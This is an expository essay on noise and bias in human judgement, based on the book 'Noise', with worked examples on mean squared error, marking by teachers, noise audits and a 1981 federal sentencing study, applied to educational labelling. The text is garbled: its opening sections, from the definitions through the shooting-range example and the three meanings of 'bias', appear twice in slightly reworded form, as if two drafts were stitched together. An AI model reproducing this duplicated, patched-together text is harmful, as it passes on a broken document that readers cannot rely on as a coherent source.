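# Noise and bias in human judgement, and what the distinction means for labelling in education and other expert assessment

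## What noise and bias are, and how they add up to error

Noise and bias are the two components of error in human judgement. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements. A panel of examiners that marks an essay four points too high on average has a bias of four points. Noise is unwanted variability in judgements of the same case. If the examiners' marks for that essay range from 52 to 71, their marking is noisy, whatever mark the essay deserves. A set of judgements can have one without the other, but most real sets have some of both.

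Scientists had long used the distinction for measuring instruments when *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, introduced it to general readers. Kahneman, a psychologist, had studied bias throughout his career. He explained in Evan Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he turned to noise because of a study of insurance underwriters, who decide what premium to charge for a risk. The three describe the result in a New York Times essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021). Forty-eight underwriters at one large company priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent of the pair's average premium.

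In schools and educational research, people often make judgements that somebody else with the same job might have made differently. For example, an examiner marks a script, an inspector rates a lesson, a research assistant labels a pupil "engaged" after watching a few seconds of video, or a teacher nominates a child for a gifted programme.

### Scatter, aim and the back of the target

The book opens with a shooting range. In the published excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, there are four teams of five friends. Each team shares a rifle, and each person fires one shot. Team A's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye. Team B's shots cluster just as tightly but off to one side, so the team is biased. You could predict where a sixth shot from Team B would land, and you might guess at a cause, such as a bent gunsight. Team C is noisy. Its shots land all over the target, with the bull's-eye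 roughly in the middle, and they don't help you predict where a sixth would land. Team D's shots are both widely spread and off to one side.

If you look at the targets from the back, you see the holes but not the bull's-eye. Teams C and D still look noisy, and you can measure their scatter as well as before. But Teams A and B look the same, so you can't tell which team is accurate and which has the bent gunsight.

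Measuring noise takes only several independent judgements of the same case, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which in most professional judgement nobody has to hand. An exam board can give twenty scripts to ten examiners and compute the scatter in the marks for each script (the book's term for this is a *noise audit*), but it can't look up the mark each script deserves.

It also means that close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten examiners who agree to within a point are not Team C or Team D, but they could still be Team B. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives a medical example. Radiation oncologists draw an outline round a tumour on a scan so that the machine knows where to aim. If three doctors all leave out the same piece of the tumour, their outlines coincide almost perfectly, but all three would miss the same cancer. Three other doctors might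 draw outlines that wander in and out around the real edge. Someone who only compared the outlines with one another would worry about the second group but not the first.

Everyday instruments can also be biased or noisy. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it shows a new number each time you step on it. You can detect the noise in seconds by stepping on and off, but to detect the bias you need a more accurate scale.

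### Three things people mean by "bias"

The word "bias" causes more confusion than any other in this subject, because it has at least three meanings, and writers slide between them.

In the mathematics of error, bias means *average error*, with no psychological or moral implication. Sales forecasts that run consistently high have a positive bias, and so does a thermometer that reads half a degree warm.

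Psychologists also use the word "bias" for a mechanism in the mind that pushes a person's judgement. Kahneman gave The Conversation an example from fingerprint analysis. If an examiner with no other information about the case declares a match, then later finds the same print inconclusive, the difference is noise. If the verdict changes because someone mentioned that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, the extra information has biased the judgement.

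Psychological biases can cause average error, but they can also cause noise without any average error. Imagine that half the examiners hear that the suspect confessed and the other half hear that the suspect has an alibi. The same bias affects all of them, but it pushes the two halves in opposite directions, so their judgements scatter. Sibony noticed this while advising companies. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, he tells Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that he was drawn to the topic because the effect of bias often turned out to be random where he would have expected it to be predictable.

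Finally, *social bias* is discrimination against a group. Kahneman and his co-authors treat it as a kind of average error, distinct from noise. That is right when the prejudice is widespread. If nearly every teacher in a district rates girls' mathematics lower than equally good work by boys, the ratings of girls have a negative average error. But prejudice can also vary from person to person. Kahneman and colleagues point out that a company's hiring could be unbiased overall if some of its recruiters favour men and others favour women, though it would still hire many of the wrong people. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review notice of the book, extends the point to caste discrimination, which only people who can read the signals of caste are able to practise. If three of an office's thirty managers can read them, their discrimination would show up mostly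 as a difference between managers, which is noise. I find this objection persuasive. It implies that a low average error does not show that an institution is free of discrimination.

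## What noise and bias are, and how they add up to error

Noise and bias are the two components of error in human judgement. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements. If a panel of examiners marks an essay four points too high on average, its bias is four points. Noise is unwanted variability in judgements of the same case. If the examiners' marks for that essay range from 52 to 71, their marking is noisy, whatever mark the essay deserves. A set of judgements can have either one without the other, but most real sets have some of both.

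Scientists had long distinguished noise from bias in measuring instruments when *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, brought the distinction to general readers. Kahneman had studied bias throughout his career. He explained in Evan Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he turned to noise because of a study of insurance underwriters, the people who decide what premium to charge for a risk. The three describe the study in a New York Times essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021). Forty-eight underwriters at one large company priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent of the pair's average premium.

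Many judgements in schools and educational research could have been made by someone else with the same job, who might have judged differently. For example, an examiner marks a script, an inspector rates a lesson, a research assistant watches a few seconds of video and labels the pupil "engaged", or a teacher nominates a child for a gifted programme.

### Scatter, aim and the back of the target

The book's opening example, published in the excerpt *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, is a shooting range with four teams of five friends. Each team shares a rifle, and each person fires one shot. Team A's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye. Team B is biased, because its shots cluster off to one side. You could make a good guess at where a sixth shot from Team B would land, and you might guess at a cause, such as a bent gunsight. Team C is noisy, because its shots land all over the target,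 with the bull's-eye roughly in the middle. You could learn very little about a sixth shot from the first five. Team D's shots are both widely spread and off to one side.

From the back of the targets, you can see the holes but not the bull's-eye. Teams C and D are still visibly noisy, and you can measure their scatter as well as before, but you can no longer tell whether Team A or Team B is the accurate one.

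Measuring noise requires only several independent judgements of the same case, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which nobody has to hand in most professional judgement. An exam board can give the same twenty scripts to ten examiners and compute the scatter of the marks for each script (a *noise audit*, in the book's term), but it can't look up the mark each script deserves.

Close agreement is therefore also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Ten examiners who agree to within a point are not Team C or Team D, but they could still be Team B, with a shared bias. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives a medical example. Radiation oncologists outline a tumour on a scan to mark the area for treatment. If three doctors all leave out the same piece of the tumour, their outlines nearly coincide, and all three would miss the same cancer. Three other doctors might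 draw outlines that vary around the tumour's real edge. Someone comparing the drawings would worry about the second group and have no reason to worry about the first.

A bathroom scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it shows a different number each time you step on it. You can detect the noise in a minute by stepping on and off, but to detect the bias you need a more accurate scale.

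### Three things people mean by "bias"

The word "bias" has at least three meanings, and writers slide between them.

In the mathematics, bias means *average error*, and the term implies nothing psychological or moral. Sales forecasts that are consistently too high have a positive bias, and so does a thermometer that reads half a degree too warm.

Psychologists also use "bias" for a mechanism in the mind that pushes a person's judgement. Kahneman gave The Conversation an example from fingerprint analysis. An examiner with no other information about the case declares a print a match, then some time later finds the same print inconclusive. That inconsistency is noise. If the verdict changes because someone mentioned that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, the examiner is showing bias, because the extra information pushed the judgement.

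A psychological bias of this kind can cause noise without producing any average error. If half the examiners hear that the suspect confessed and the other half hear that the suspect has an alibi, the same mechanism pushes the two halves in opposite directions, and an outside observer sees scatter. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that he came to the topic because, in his work with companies, the effect of bias had often turned out to be random where he expected it to be predictable.

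Kahneman and his co-authors treat discrimination against a group, or *social bias*, as a kind of average error, distinct from noise. That is right when the prejudice is widespread. If nearly every teacher in a district rates girls' mathematics below equally good work by boys, the ratings of girls have a negative average error. But prejudice may also be patchy. Kahneman and his co-authors themselves point out that a company's hiring could be unbiased overall if some recruiters favour men and others favour women, though it would still make many bad choices. A law review notice of the book, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, extends the point to caste discrimination, which only people who can read the signals of caste can practise. If three managers out of thirty can read them, their discrimination will show up largely as a difference between managers, which is noise.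 This is a good objection, and it means that an institution with a small average error may still discriminate.

Bias is an average error, so whether an error counts as bias or noise can depend on which set of judgements is averaged. Suppose one judge grants parole to 95 percent of applicants and another grants it to 5 percent of the same applicants. Vasant Dhar, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls this an example of bias, which may be fair for each judge taken alone. For the courthouse as a whole, the difference between the two judges' biases is part of the system's noise, the part called level noise in the book.

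Average error can't be seen in a single case, and neither can noise. One hole to the left of the bull's-eye could have come from Team B or from Team C. Kahneman says in several interviews that you can recognise bias in a single decision but never noise. When a woman loses a job because she is a woman, though, we see the mechanism, which is discrimination, and not the average error.

### True values, constructs and labels

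A judgement can be in error only if it has a *true value*, which is the answer the judge is trying to reach, whether or not anyone can check it. A *predictive judgement* is about a fact that someone could in principle check, such as how much an insurer will pay out on a policy or whether a pupil will pass in June. An *evaluative judgement*, such as what sentence is fair or which of two essays shows more originality, depends partly on values.

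Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein place professional judgement between computation, where two different answers mean that somebody has made a mistake, and taste, where different answers are not a problem. Professional judgement carries an expectation of "bounded disagreement", a phrase that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes from the book. Reasonable professionals may differ, but not by too much. Noise covers only the variability that somebody has reason not to want. You don't want all your film reviewers to be identical, as Kahneman told Nesterak, but you do want an organisation that issues marks, premiums or diagnoses to judge consistently.

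A *construct* is a quality, such as engagement or giftedness, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from signs. A *label* is a category or score that a person or program, the *labeller*, attaches to a piece of data. *Reliability* is whether repeated judgements agree, and *validity* is whether they capture what they are meant to capture. On the shooting range, you can assess reliability from the back of the target, but to assess validity you need to see the bullseye on the front.

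### The error equation

Adding bias and noise together requires a single measure of overall error. The plain average of the errors doesn't work, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Dhar imagines two felons who should each get five years in prison but get three and seven, so the average sentence is right even though both sentences are wrong.

The usual solution, which goes back to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss in the late 1700s, is to square each error, so that none is negative, and then take the average. This is the *mean squared error*, or MSE. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Kahneman explained bias and noise with the example of measuring a line many times with a very finely divided ruler. The readings will not all be the same. The average of the errors is the bias and their variability is the noise, and he holds that this transfers exactly to judgement.

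One reason to square errors, rather than just drop their minus signs, is that anyone who thinks it sensible to average several measurements has in effect already accepted squared error. Suppose three readings of the line are 10, 11 and 15 millimetres. Most people would take the average, 12, as their best estimate. The squared distances from 12 add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and any other estimate gives a larger total (11, for example, gives 17). If we added up the plain distances instead, the best estimate would be the middle reading, 11.

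With that measure in hand, the equation takes a few lines of algebra. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be several judgements of the same case, and let $T$ be the true value. The error of judgement $i$ is

$$e_i = x_i - T.$$

The bias $b$ is the average of these errors. Subtract it from each error and call what remains $r_i$. The book's name for this remainder is the "noisy error" of the judgement:

$$e_i = b + r_i.$$

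The remainders must average zero, since we have just subtracted the average. Now square both sides:

$$e_i^2 = b^2 + 2b\,r_i + r_i^2.$$

Take the average over all the judgements. The first term is the same for every judgement, so it stays $b^2$. The middle term is $2b$ times the average of the remainders, which is zero, so it drops out. The last term becomes the average squared remainder. This is the variance of the errors, the square of their standard deviation, and the standard deviation is what we are calling noise. So

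$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

$T$ is the same for every judgement of the case, so subtracting it shifts all the judgements together and leaves their spread unchanged. The standard deviation of the errors therefore equals the standard deviation of the judgements, and you can compute it without knowing $T$. You need $T$ to compute $b$, which is why you can see noise but not bias from the back of the target.

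You can try the whole thing with a stopwatch. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, suggest recording five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking at the screen. Here the true value is beyond dispute. Suppose your laps came out like this:

| Lap (seconds) | Error | Noisy error | Error squared | Noisy error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| 9.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
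| 9.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 9.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 9.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | **−0.8** | **0.0** | **0.80** | **0.16** |

Your internal clock runs fast, with a bias of −0.8 seconds. The noise is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4 seconds. The squared bias (0.64) and the squared noise (0.16) add up to the mean squared error of 0.80. The equation does not assume that the judgements follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

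Dhar compares the equation to Pythagoras's theorem. Bias and noise are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the square root of the MSE is the long side. Bias and noise are independent in the sense that you can lengthen one side without changing the other. In real people, though, they don't necessarily have separate causes, because, as we have already seen, one psychological mechanism can produce either.

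The equation applies to one case at a time, and pooling cases can hide bias. Suppose every labeller rates quiet pupils' engagement two points too low and talkative pupils' two points too high. The labellers agree on every pupil, so there is no noise between them. If half the class is quiet and half is talkative, the average error over the class is also zero. Yet every rating is two points off, and the MSE is 4. The bias shows up only when you compute it separately for each pupil, or at least for each type of pupil.

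### Why noise counts as much as bias

Chapter 5 of the book gives an example of forecasts of a product's market share, which turns out to be 34 percent. The forecasts follow a bell curve with an average of 44 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, so bias and noise are both 10 points. Squared, each adds 100 to the mean squared error (MSE), for a total of 200.

Most people who look at this set of forecasts will see a bias problem. The true value lies one standard deviation below the average forecast, and about 84 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so 84 percent of the forecasts are too high. It looks as if everybody is too optimistic. But the two components are equal, and the consequence is easy to check:

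- Halve the noise and leave the bias alone. The MSE falls from 200 to 100 + 25 = 125.
- Halve the bias and leave the noise alone. The MSE falls from 200 to 25 + 100 = 125.

The improvement is the same, but the results look very different. With the noise halved, the true value lies two standard deviations below the average forecast, and about 98 percent of forecasts are too high. With the bias halved, only about 69 percent are too high. An executive who saw the less noisy forecasts would probably think things had got worse, because almost everyone now errs in the same direction.

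The main practical claim that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw from this, which Hai-Jew quotes at length, is that cutting noise reduces overall error as much as cutting bias by the same amount, so organisations should give both the same priority. This holds when bias and noise are equal to begin with, or when "amount" refers to the squared quantities. Otherwise, taking one point off the larger component reduces error more. For example, with a bias of 1 and noise of 2, the MSE is 1 + 4 = 5. Taking one point off the noise lowers it to 2, while taking one point off the bias lowers it only to 4.

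If anything, this strengthens the case for reducing noise, because Kahneman suspects that noise is larger than bias in many situations. But it also makes that case depend on facts about each line of work.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

The most obvious way to get rid of noise is to ask several people and average their answers. Suppose again that judges have a shared bias of 1 point and noise of 2 points. If their noisy errors are independent, the variance of the average of $n$ judgements is the variance of one judgement divided by $n$. Noise squared therefore drops from 4 to $4/n$. The bias is the same in every judgement, so it survives in the average untouched:

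$$\text{MSE} = 1 + \frac{4}{n}.$$

| Independent judges | Noise of the average | MSE | Part of the MSE due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 96% |

Three extra judges take the MSE from 5 to 2, but no number of judges could take it below 1. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to twelve independent judgements, whose average has 0.29 times the noise of a single judgement (that is, $1/\sqrt{12}$) and all of the common bias. The value of a second or third marker therefore depends on how much of the error is noise and how much is shared bias. In a noisy and fairly unbiased system, adding markers is the most cost-effective way to reduce error. Where the markers share a misconception, adding more mostly increases confidence in the result without making it much more accurate.

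This calculation depends on the judges' errors being independent. Sibony gives the example of a meeting about next year's inflation rate. If everyone writes down a figure first, the figures will differ a lot. If the boss speaks first, the others drift towards the boss's number. Averaging then removes much less error, because the participants now have errors in common. Suppose our four judges' noise errors are correlated at 0.5. The variance of their average is then 2.5 instead of 1, the MSE is 3.5 instead of 2, and however many judges you add, the MSE never falls below 3. For the same reason, asking yourself twice helps much less than asking someone else. Hai-Jew reports an estimate by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler that it gives roughly a tenth of the gain.

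Labels are often categories, which can't be averaged, so researchers take a majority vote instead. Like averaging, voting reduces scatter, but it can do harm when labellers share a bias. Suppose a pupil is quietly absorbed in a problem, and each labeller independently has a 60 percent chance of calling the pupil "disengaged" because quiet pupils look that way. One labeller will be wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three 65 percent, and a majority of eleven 75 percent. Larger panels therefore label such pupils more consistently but less accurately.

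Bias does less damage when only the order of the candidates matters. If a judge gives every candidate three extra points, the ranking doesn't change. *Decision System Engineering* makes the same observation about judges who score competing AI models. Noise can still change the ranking, and so can a bias that affects only some candidates. But many decisions in education use a fixed cut-off, such as a pass mark or an entry score, and there three extra points for everybody will let some people through who should have failed.

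### Where the equation stops

The equation follows from algebra if there is a true value and we agree to use squared error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge problems with both conditions.

Squared error treats an overestimate and an equally large underestimate as equally bad. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a sceptical book review, quotes the book's admission that the costs of error "would rarely be symmetrical". The book's example is a lift manufacturer estimating a maximum load. Underestimating it wastes some money, while overestimating it can kill people. An insurer also loses money by both overpricing and underpricing, and there is no reason to think the losses are equal.

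Squaring also gives large errors heavy weight, so the MSE can fall when everyone gives the same wrong answer, a result that the reviewer in Prospect finds counterintuitive. If all the noise is removed from the market-share forecasts, so that every forecaster says 44 percent, the MSE halves from 200 to 100. But if a forecast is useful only when it lands within five points of the truth, removing the noise cuts the share of useful forecasts from about 24 percent to zero.

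This problem can be handled fairly well when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. An engineer can estimate a lift's maximum load as accurately as possible, then decide separately how much safety margin to add. The problem is harder to handle for yes-or-no labels. These are either right or wrong, so removing extreme errors doesn't help a pupil who still gets the wrong label. The useful measure here is the share of wrong labels for each type of case, and the voting example shows that this share can rise while the scatter falls.

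The other condition is a true value, and here the authors concede more. On page 67 they write that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because without a true value the idea of error is "far more difficult to apply". The reviewer in Prospect objects that criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, is this sort of judgement. If no sentence is objectively correct, there is no true value for sentences to scatter around.

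Noise is still a problem when there is no true value to compare judgements against, though the argument against it is narrower than the one the equation supports. Two people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances should not get sentences years apart because different judges heard their cases. That is unfair even if no one can name the right sentence, and the scatter can still be measured. But without a true value, nobody can show that reducing the scatter makes sentences more correct, or that the average sentence is a good one.

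Whether an educational label can be checked against a true value can depend on what people mean by it. If a school takes "gifted" to mean "will score in the top tenth of the state test in two years' time", it can compare its labels with the eventual scores and compute bias, noise and MSE. But many teachers and parents mean something else, such as an unusual quality of mind or a claim to a place on a special programme, and no test result would settle that. "Engaged" is even harder to check. There may well be a fact about whether a pupil was thinking about the lesson at 10:42, but a labeller can observe only posture, gaze and keystrokes, and labellers disagree partly about what should count as engagement.

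As long as these labels have a true value, even an unknowable one, their MSE cannot be smaller than noise squared. If labellers' ratings of the same clip on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, their typical error (the square root of the MSE) is at least one point, whatever the true rating is. Low noise does not limit bias, however, so the error can still be large.

When the true value is unknown, researchers often use the labellers' own average or majority verdict as the "ground truth" and measure everyone against that. If they use the average, the measured bias is always zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. That zero is a product of the method and gives no information about the pupils. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, argues that high agreement may reflect only rules of thumb that the labellers share, unless researchers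 document how disagreements relate to the definition of the construct. If all the labellers take eyes on the screen as the sign of engagement, they will agree well, but they will all mislabel a pupil who stares at the ceiling while working out the answer. Many studies don't measure agreement at all. The paper cites a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5 percent of the articles had no reliability measure or coding protocol, so their readers can't even tell how noisy the labels are.

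## The parts of noise and how they are measured

System noise is all the noise among people who should be interchangeable, such as the examiners who mark one paper or the judges who sit in one courthouse. Part of it is *level noise*, which arises because some judges are more severe than others across the board. The rest is *pattern noise*. Judges respond differently to particular cases, so one examiner may be hard on an essay that another likes, even if the two are equally severe on average. In *Noise*, an equation of the same shape as the error equation joins the two parts:

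$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

### Three teachers and three essays

Suppose three teachers independently mark the same three essays out of ten.

| Teacher | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Teacher's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| **Essay's average** | **3** | **5** | **7** | **5** |

System noise is the scatter within each column. All three teachers give essay 1 a mark of 3, so its variance is zero. The marks for essay 2 are 3, 6 and 6, with an average of 5. Their squared distances from that average are 4, 1 and 1, so the variance is 2. Essay 3 also has a variance of 2. The three variances average 1.33, which is system noise squared, so system noise is 1.15 marks. Differences between the columns don't count as noise, because marking is meant to distinguish good essays from weak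 ones.

Level noise is calculated from the teachers' averages in the right-hand column. Teacher A's average is one mark below the overall average of 5, B's equals it, and C's is one mark above. The squares of these differences (−1, 0 and 1) average 0.67, which is the level noise squared.

To get pattern noise, work out the mark you would expect if severity were the only difference between the teachers, then see how far the real mark departs from it. Teacher A is one mark severe and essay 2 averages 5, so you would expect A to give it a 4. A gave it a 3, so the departure is −1. The full set looks like this:

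| Teacher | Expected marks | Real marks | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 3, 6 | +1, −1, 0 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 6, 6 | 0, +1, −1 |
| C | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 6, 9 | −1, 0, +1 |

Six of the nine departures have a square of 1 and the other three are zero, so the average square is 6/9, or 0.67. That is pattern noise squared, and 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33, as the equation requires. The sum is exact because each teacher's departures add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes when you square "severity plus departure" and average over the essays, as it does in the error equation.

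The teachers' perfect agreement on essay 1 is partly an accident. A is a severe marker but was generous to that essay by A's own standards, while C is a lenient marker but was harsh to it by C's, and these departures cancelled the difference in their severity. If the head of department corrects for severity by adding a mark to everything A gave and taking one off everything C gave, essay 1's marks become 4, 3 and 2. The marks for that essay now differ, although the correction halves system noise squared over the three essays.

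### Stable pattern noise and occasion noise

Teacher B gave essay 2 one mark more than expected. B may have a lasting taste for essays that take a firm position, and would give the same mark again next month. This is *stable pattern noise*. Or B may have read it in a good mood just after lunch, which is *occasion noise*. Since both produce the same 6 in the table, a single round of marking can't separate them. The book's equation for this further split, which Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, quote from it, is

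$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2.$$

You can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise if the same people judge the same cases again. Suppose the teachers re-mark all three essays a month later, and three of the nine marks change by one point. The average squared change is 3/9, or 0.33. Both marks in each pair contain occasion noise, so half of that, about 0.17, is occasion noise squared. This leaves about 0.50 of the 0.67 for stable pattern noise squared.

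When a teacher marks the same essay twice, memory can distort the measurement of noise. A teacher who recalls giving an essay a 6 will probably give it a 6 again, which makes the estimate of occasion noise too small and that of stable pattern noise too large. A long gap between the rounds helps, but the teacher's standards may change in the meantime, for instance after a training day, and a lasting change isn't occasion noise. Repeats are easier to disguise with tissue slides or fingerprints, which look much like hundreds of others, than with essays, which are easy to remember. This may be why so much of the evidence on occasion noise comes from material like slides and fingerprints.

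People often disagree with themselves when they judge the same case twice without recognising it. Kahneman and colleagues reported in a 2016 Harvard Business Review article that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. If the ratings varied equally in both rounds, about 39 percent of the variance in a pathologist's ratings was specific to one round.

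Researchers can hide repeated cases among many others, so that few people could remember exactly how they judged a case the first time. In a 1978 study of university salaries that Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 faculty volunteers assigned ranks and salaries to 175 anonymous profiles of academics, 25 of which were repeats.

Another method, *judgement analysis*, needs no repeat judgements. It grew out of a 1955 article by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, and it fits an equation that predicts one judge's verdicts on many cases from the facts of each case. The part of the verdicts that the equation predicts is the judge's "policy", and the rest is inconsistency, which Doherty and colleagues equate with occasion noise. In one study, 16 insurance agency managers assessed 200 candidates for sales jobs, each described by 66 facts. On fresh cases, the correlation between a manager's verdicts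 and that manager's own equation ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Squaring these figures shows that the policy left between half and four-fifths of the variance in a manager's verdicts unexplained.

That remainder is probably larger than occasion noise, because a manager could be consistently applying rules too complex for the equation or using facts that nobody coded. Much of any manager's policy is shared with the other managers, and only the part that differs from their average policy contributes to noise. A policy is therefore not the same as stable pattern noise, though Doherty and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

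Policies seem to be lasting features of a person. Forty accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and researchers computed each student's policy from the ratings. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own policy from a grid of all forty. Seven succeeded, though each had only a one-in-forty chance of guessing correctly. The result supports the idea that the stable part of pattern noise is distinctive to each person. Doherty and colleagues argue that some of this noise reflects honest differences of opinion.

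A third way to detect occasion noise is to study records of real decisions. Kahneman told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature. Weather has no bearing on guilt, so a link between temperature and sentences over thousands of cases is evidence of occasion noise. But the link reflects only the part of occasion noise that varies with the weather, so it can't be used to estimate the total.

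### Running a noise audit

Appendix A of the book sets out the steps an organisation has to take to run a noise audit, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises them. Kahneman and colleagues' 2016 article describes two audits they ran in financial firms with a similar protocol.

Experts from inside the organisation write the cases for a noise audit. At both financial firms, team managers wrote them. The cases must look like real work and cover the range of problems staff face, because staff who find them artificial will dismiss the results. Each case needs an answer that can be compared precisely between people, such as a sum of money or a mark. Kahneman and colleagues also wanted the executives to regard the study as their own, since an audit is of little use if the people in charge won't accept unpleasant results.

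Before anyone judges a case, the audit team asks managers how far apart they expect two professionals' judgements to be and how much disagreement they would accept. The managers also agree in advance to abide by the findings. Without a recorded guess, they could easily decide that any result was about what they had expected. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median answer among 828 senior executives was 10 percent. Executives in the two financial firms expected between 5 and 10 percent and called that acceptable, but the audits found several times as much.

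To keep judgements independent, everyone works through the cases at the same time and without contact. About 70 people in one financial firm and 50 in the other each spent around half a day on two to four cases, all on a single day so that word couldn't spread. Kahneman and colleagues didn't tell them that the study was about consistency, because they might then have compared notes or played safe. One firm described it as research into how its employees think. The team also promises anonymity, because the audit is meant to assess the organisation, not to find its worst judge.

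Afterwards, participants fill in a questionnaire on which facts mattered most to them. The answers can help explain pattern noise. For example, if half the examiners put spelling first and half put argument first, that difference is an obvious source of the scatter in their marks.

For each case, the team measures the scatter by calculating either the standard deviation of the judgements or a figure that the 2016 article calls the *noise index*. The index takes every possible pair of judges, divides the difference between their verdicts by the pair's average, and then averages the results. If one person values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the index for that pair is 50 percent.

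Executives find the index easy to understand, but it suits money better than marks. Take the three teachers again. On essay 2, A and B are three marks apart around an average of 4.5, which is 67 percent. On essay 3, B and C are also three marks apart, but around an average of 7.5, which is 40 percent. The same gap counts for more on a weak essay. The index would also change if the school renumbered a scale of 1 to 5 as 0 to 4, although no teacher would have changed their mind about anything. For marks and ratings, the standard deviation is the safer measure. (For labels that are categories, researchers use measures of agreement such as kappa.)

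An audit can split system noise into its parts only if the same people judge several cases. With a single case, you can't tell whether a high price comes from an underwriter who always charges a lot or from one who dislikes this particular risk. strategy+business gives the differences between underwriters' prices for one policy as an example of pattern noise, but those differences also include level noise. To separate occasion noise, an audit also needs some people to judge some cases twice.

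### Sixteen cases and 208 judges

The best-known decomposition in the book comes from a 1981 study of criminal sentencing, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues). In the autumn of 1979, professional interviewers visited 264 US federal district judges and spent about ninety minutes with each. The judges read sixteen short descriptions of offenders and sentenced each offender to any combination of prison time, supervised time and a fine. They were to state the time the offender should actually serve. The analysis covers 208 of the judges.

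Each description contained seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, their criminal record, whether they were the principal or an accomplice, whether they pleaded guilty or went to trial, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. Clancy and colleagues gave each fact two extreme values, such as no arrests or a dozen, and balanced the combinations to separate the effect of each fact. They then divided up the variance in the sentences.

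| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 34% | 44% | 58% |

The "judge" row is level noise and the "interactions" row is pattern noise, so noise accounts for 55 percent of the variance in prison time. In Clancy and colleagues' analysis of variance, the "case" row already includes every difference between the sixteen cases' average sentences, so the "interactions" row can contain only differences in how individual judges responded to individual cases. Clancy and colleagues describe the interactions as a mixture that includes the way one fact about a case can alter the weight of another, but all the judges share such effects, so they would fall in the "case" row and would not be noise.

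The proportions vary with the kind of punishment. Pattern noise was the largest of the three types for prison time and fines, but for supervised time the judges' general severity mattered more than their responses to particular cases. The statement "Pattern noise is the biggest", in slides on the National Academies website, therefore does not hold for supervised time.

For the prison results, *Noise* reports a mean sentence of 7.0 years, system noise of 3.4 years, and level noise and pattern noise of 2.4 years each. These figures are consistent, since 2.4² + 2.4² is about 3.4².

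They don't match the 1981 article. Its detailed results for prison time include sums of squares, the totals from which the percentages come. There were 208 × 16 = 3,328 sentences. Dividing each sum by that number and taking the square root gives:

| Component | Sum of squares | Divided by 3,328 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 23,916 | 7.2 | 2.7 years |
| Pattern noise | 37,985 | 11.4 | 3.4 years |
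| System noise | 61,901 | 18.6 | 4.3 years |

The article does not give the unit of these sums, but it has to be years. On average, a bank robbery added 33 months to the sentence and a fraud took 33 months off. In years, that effect alone contributes about 25,000 to the case sum of 49,735. In months it would contribute about 3.6 million, far more than the whole sum. The mismatch does not depend on the unit, because the published percentages are 21 for the judge and 34 for the interactions, and equal level and pattern noise would require equal percentages.

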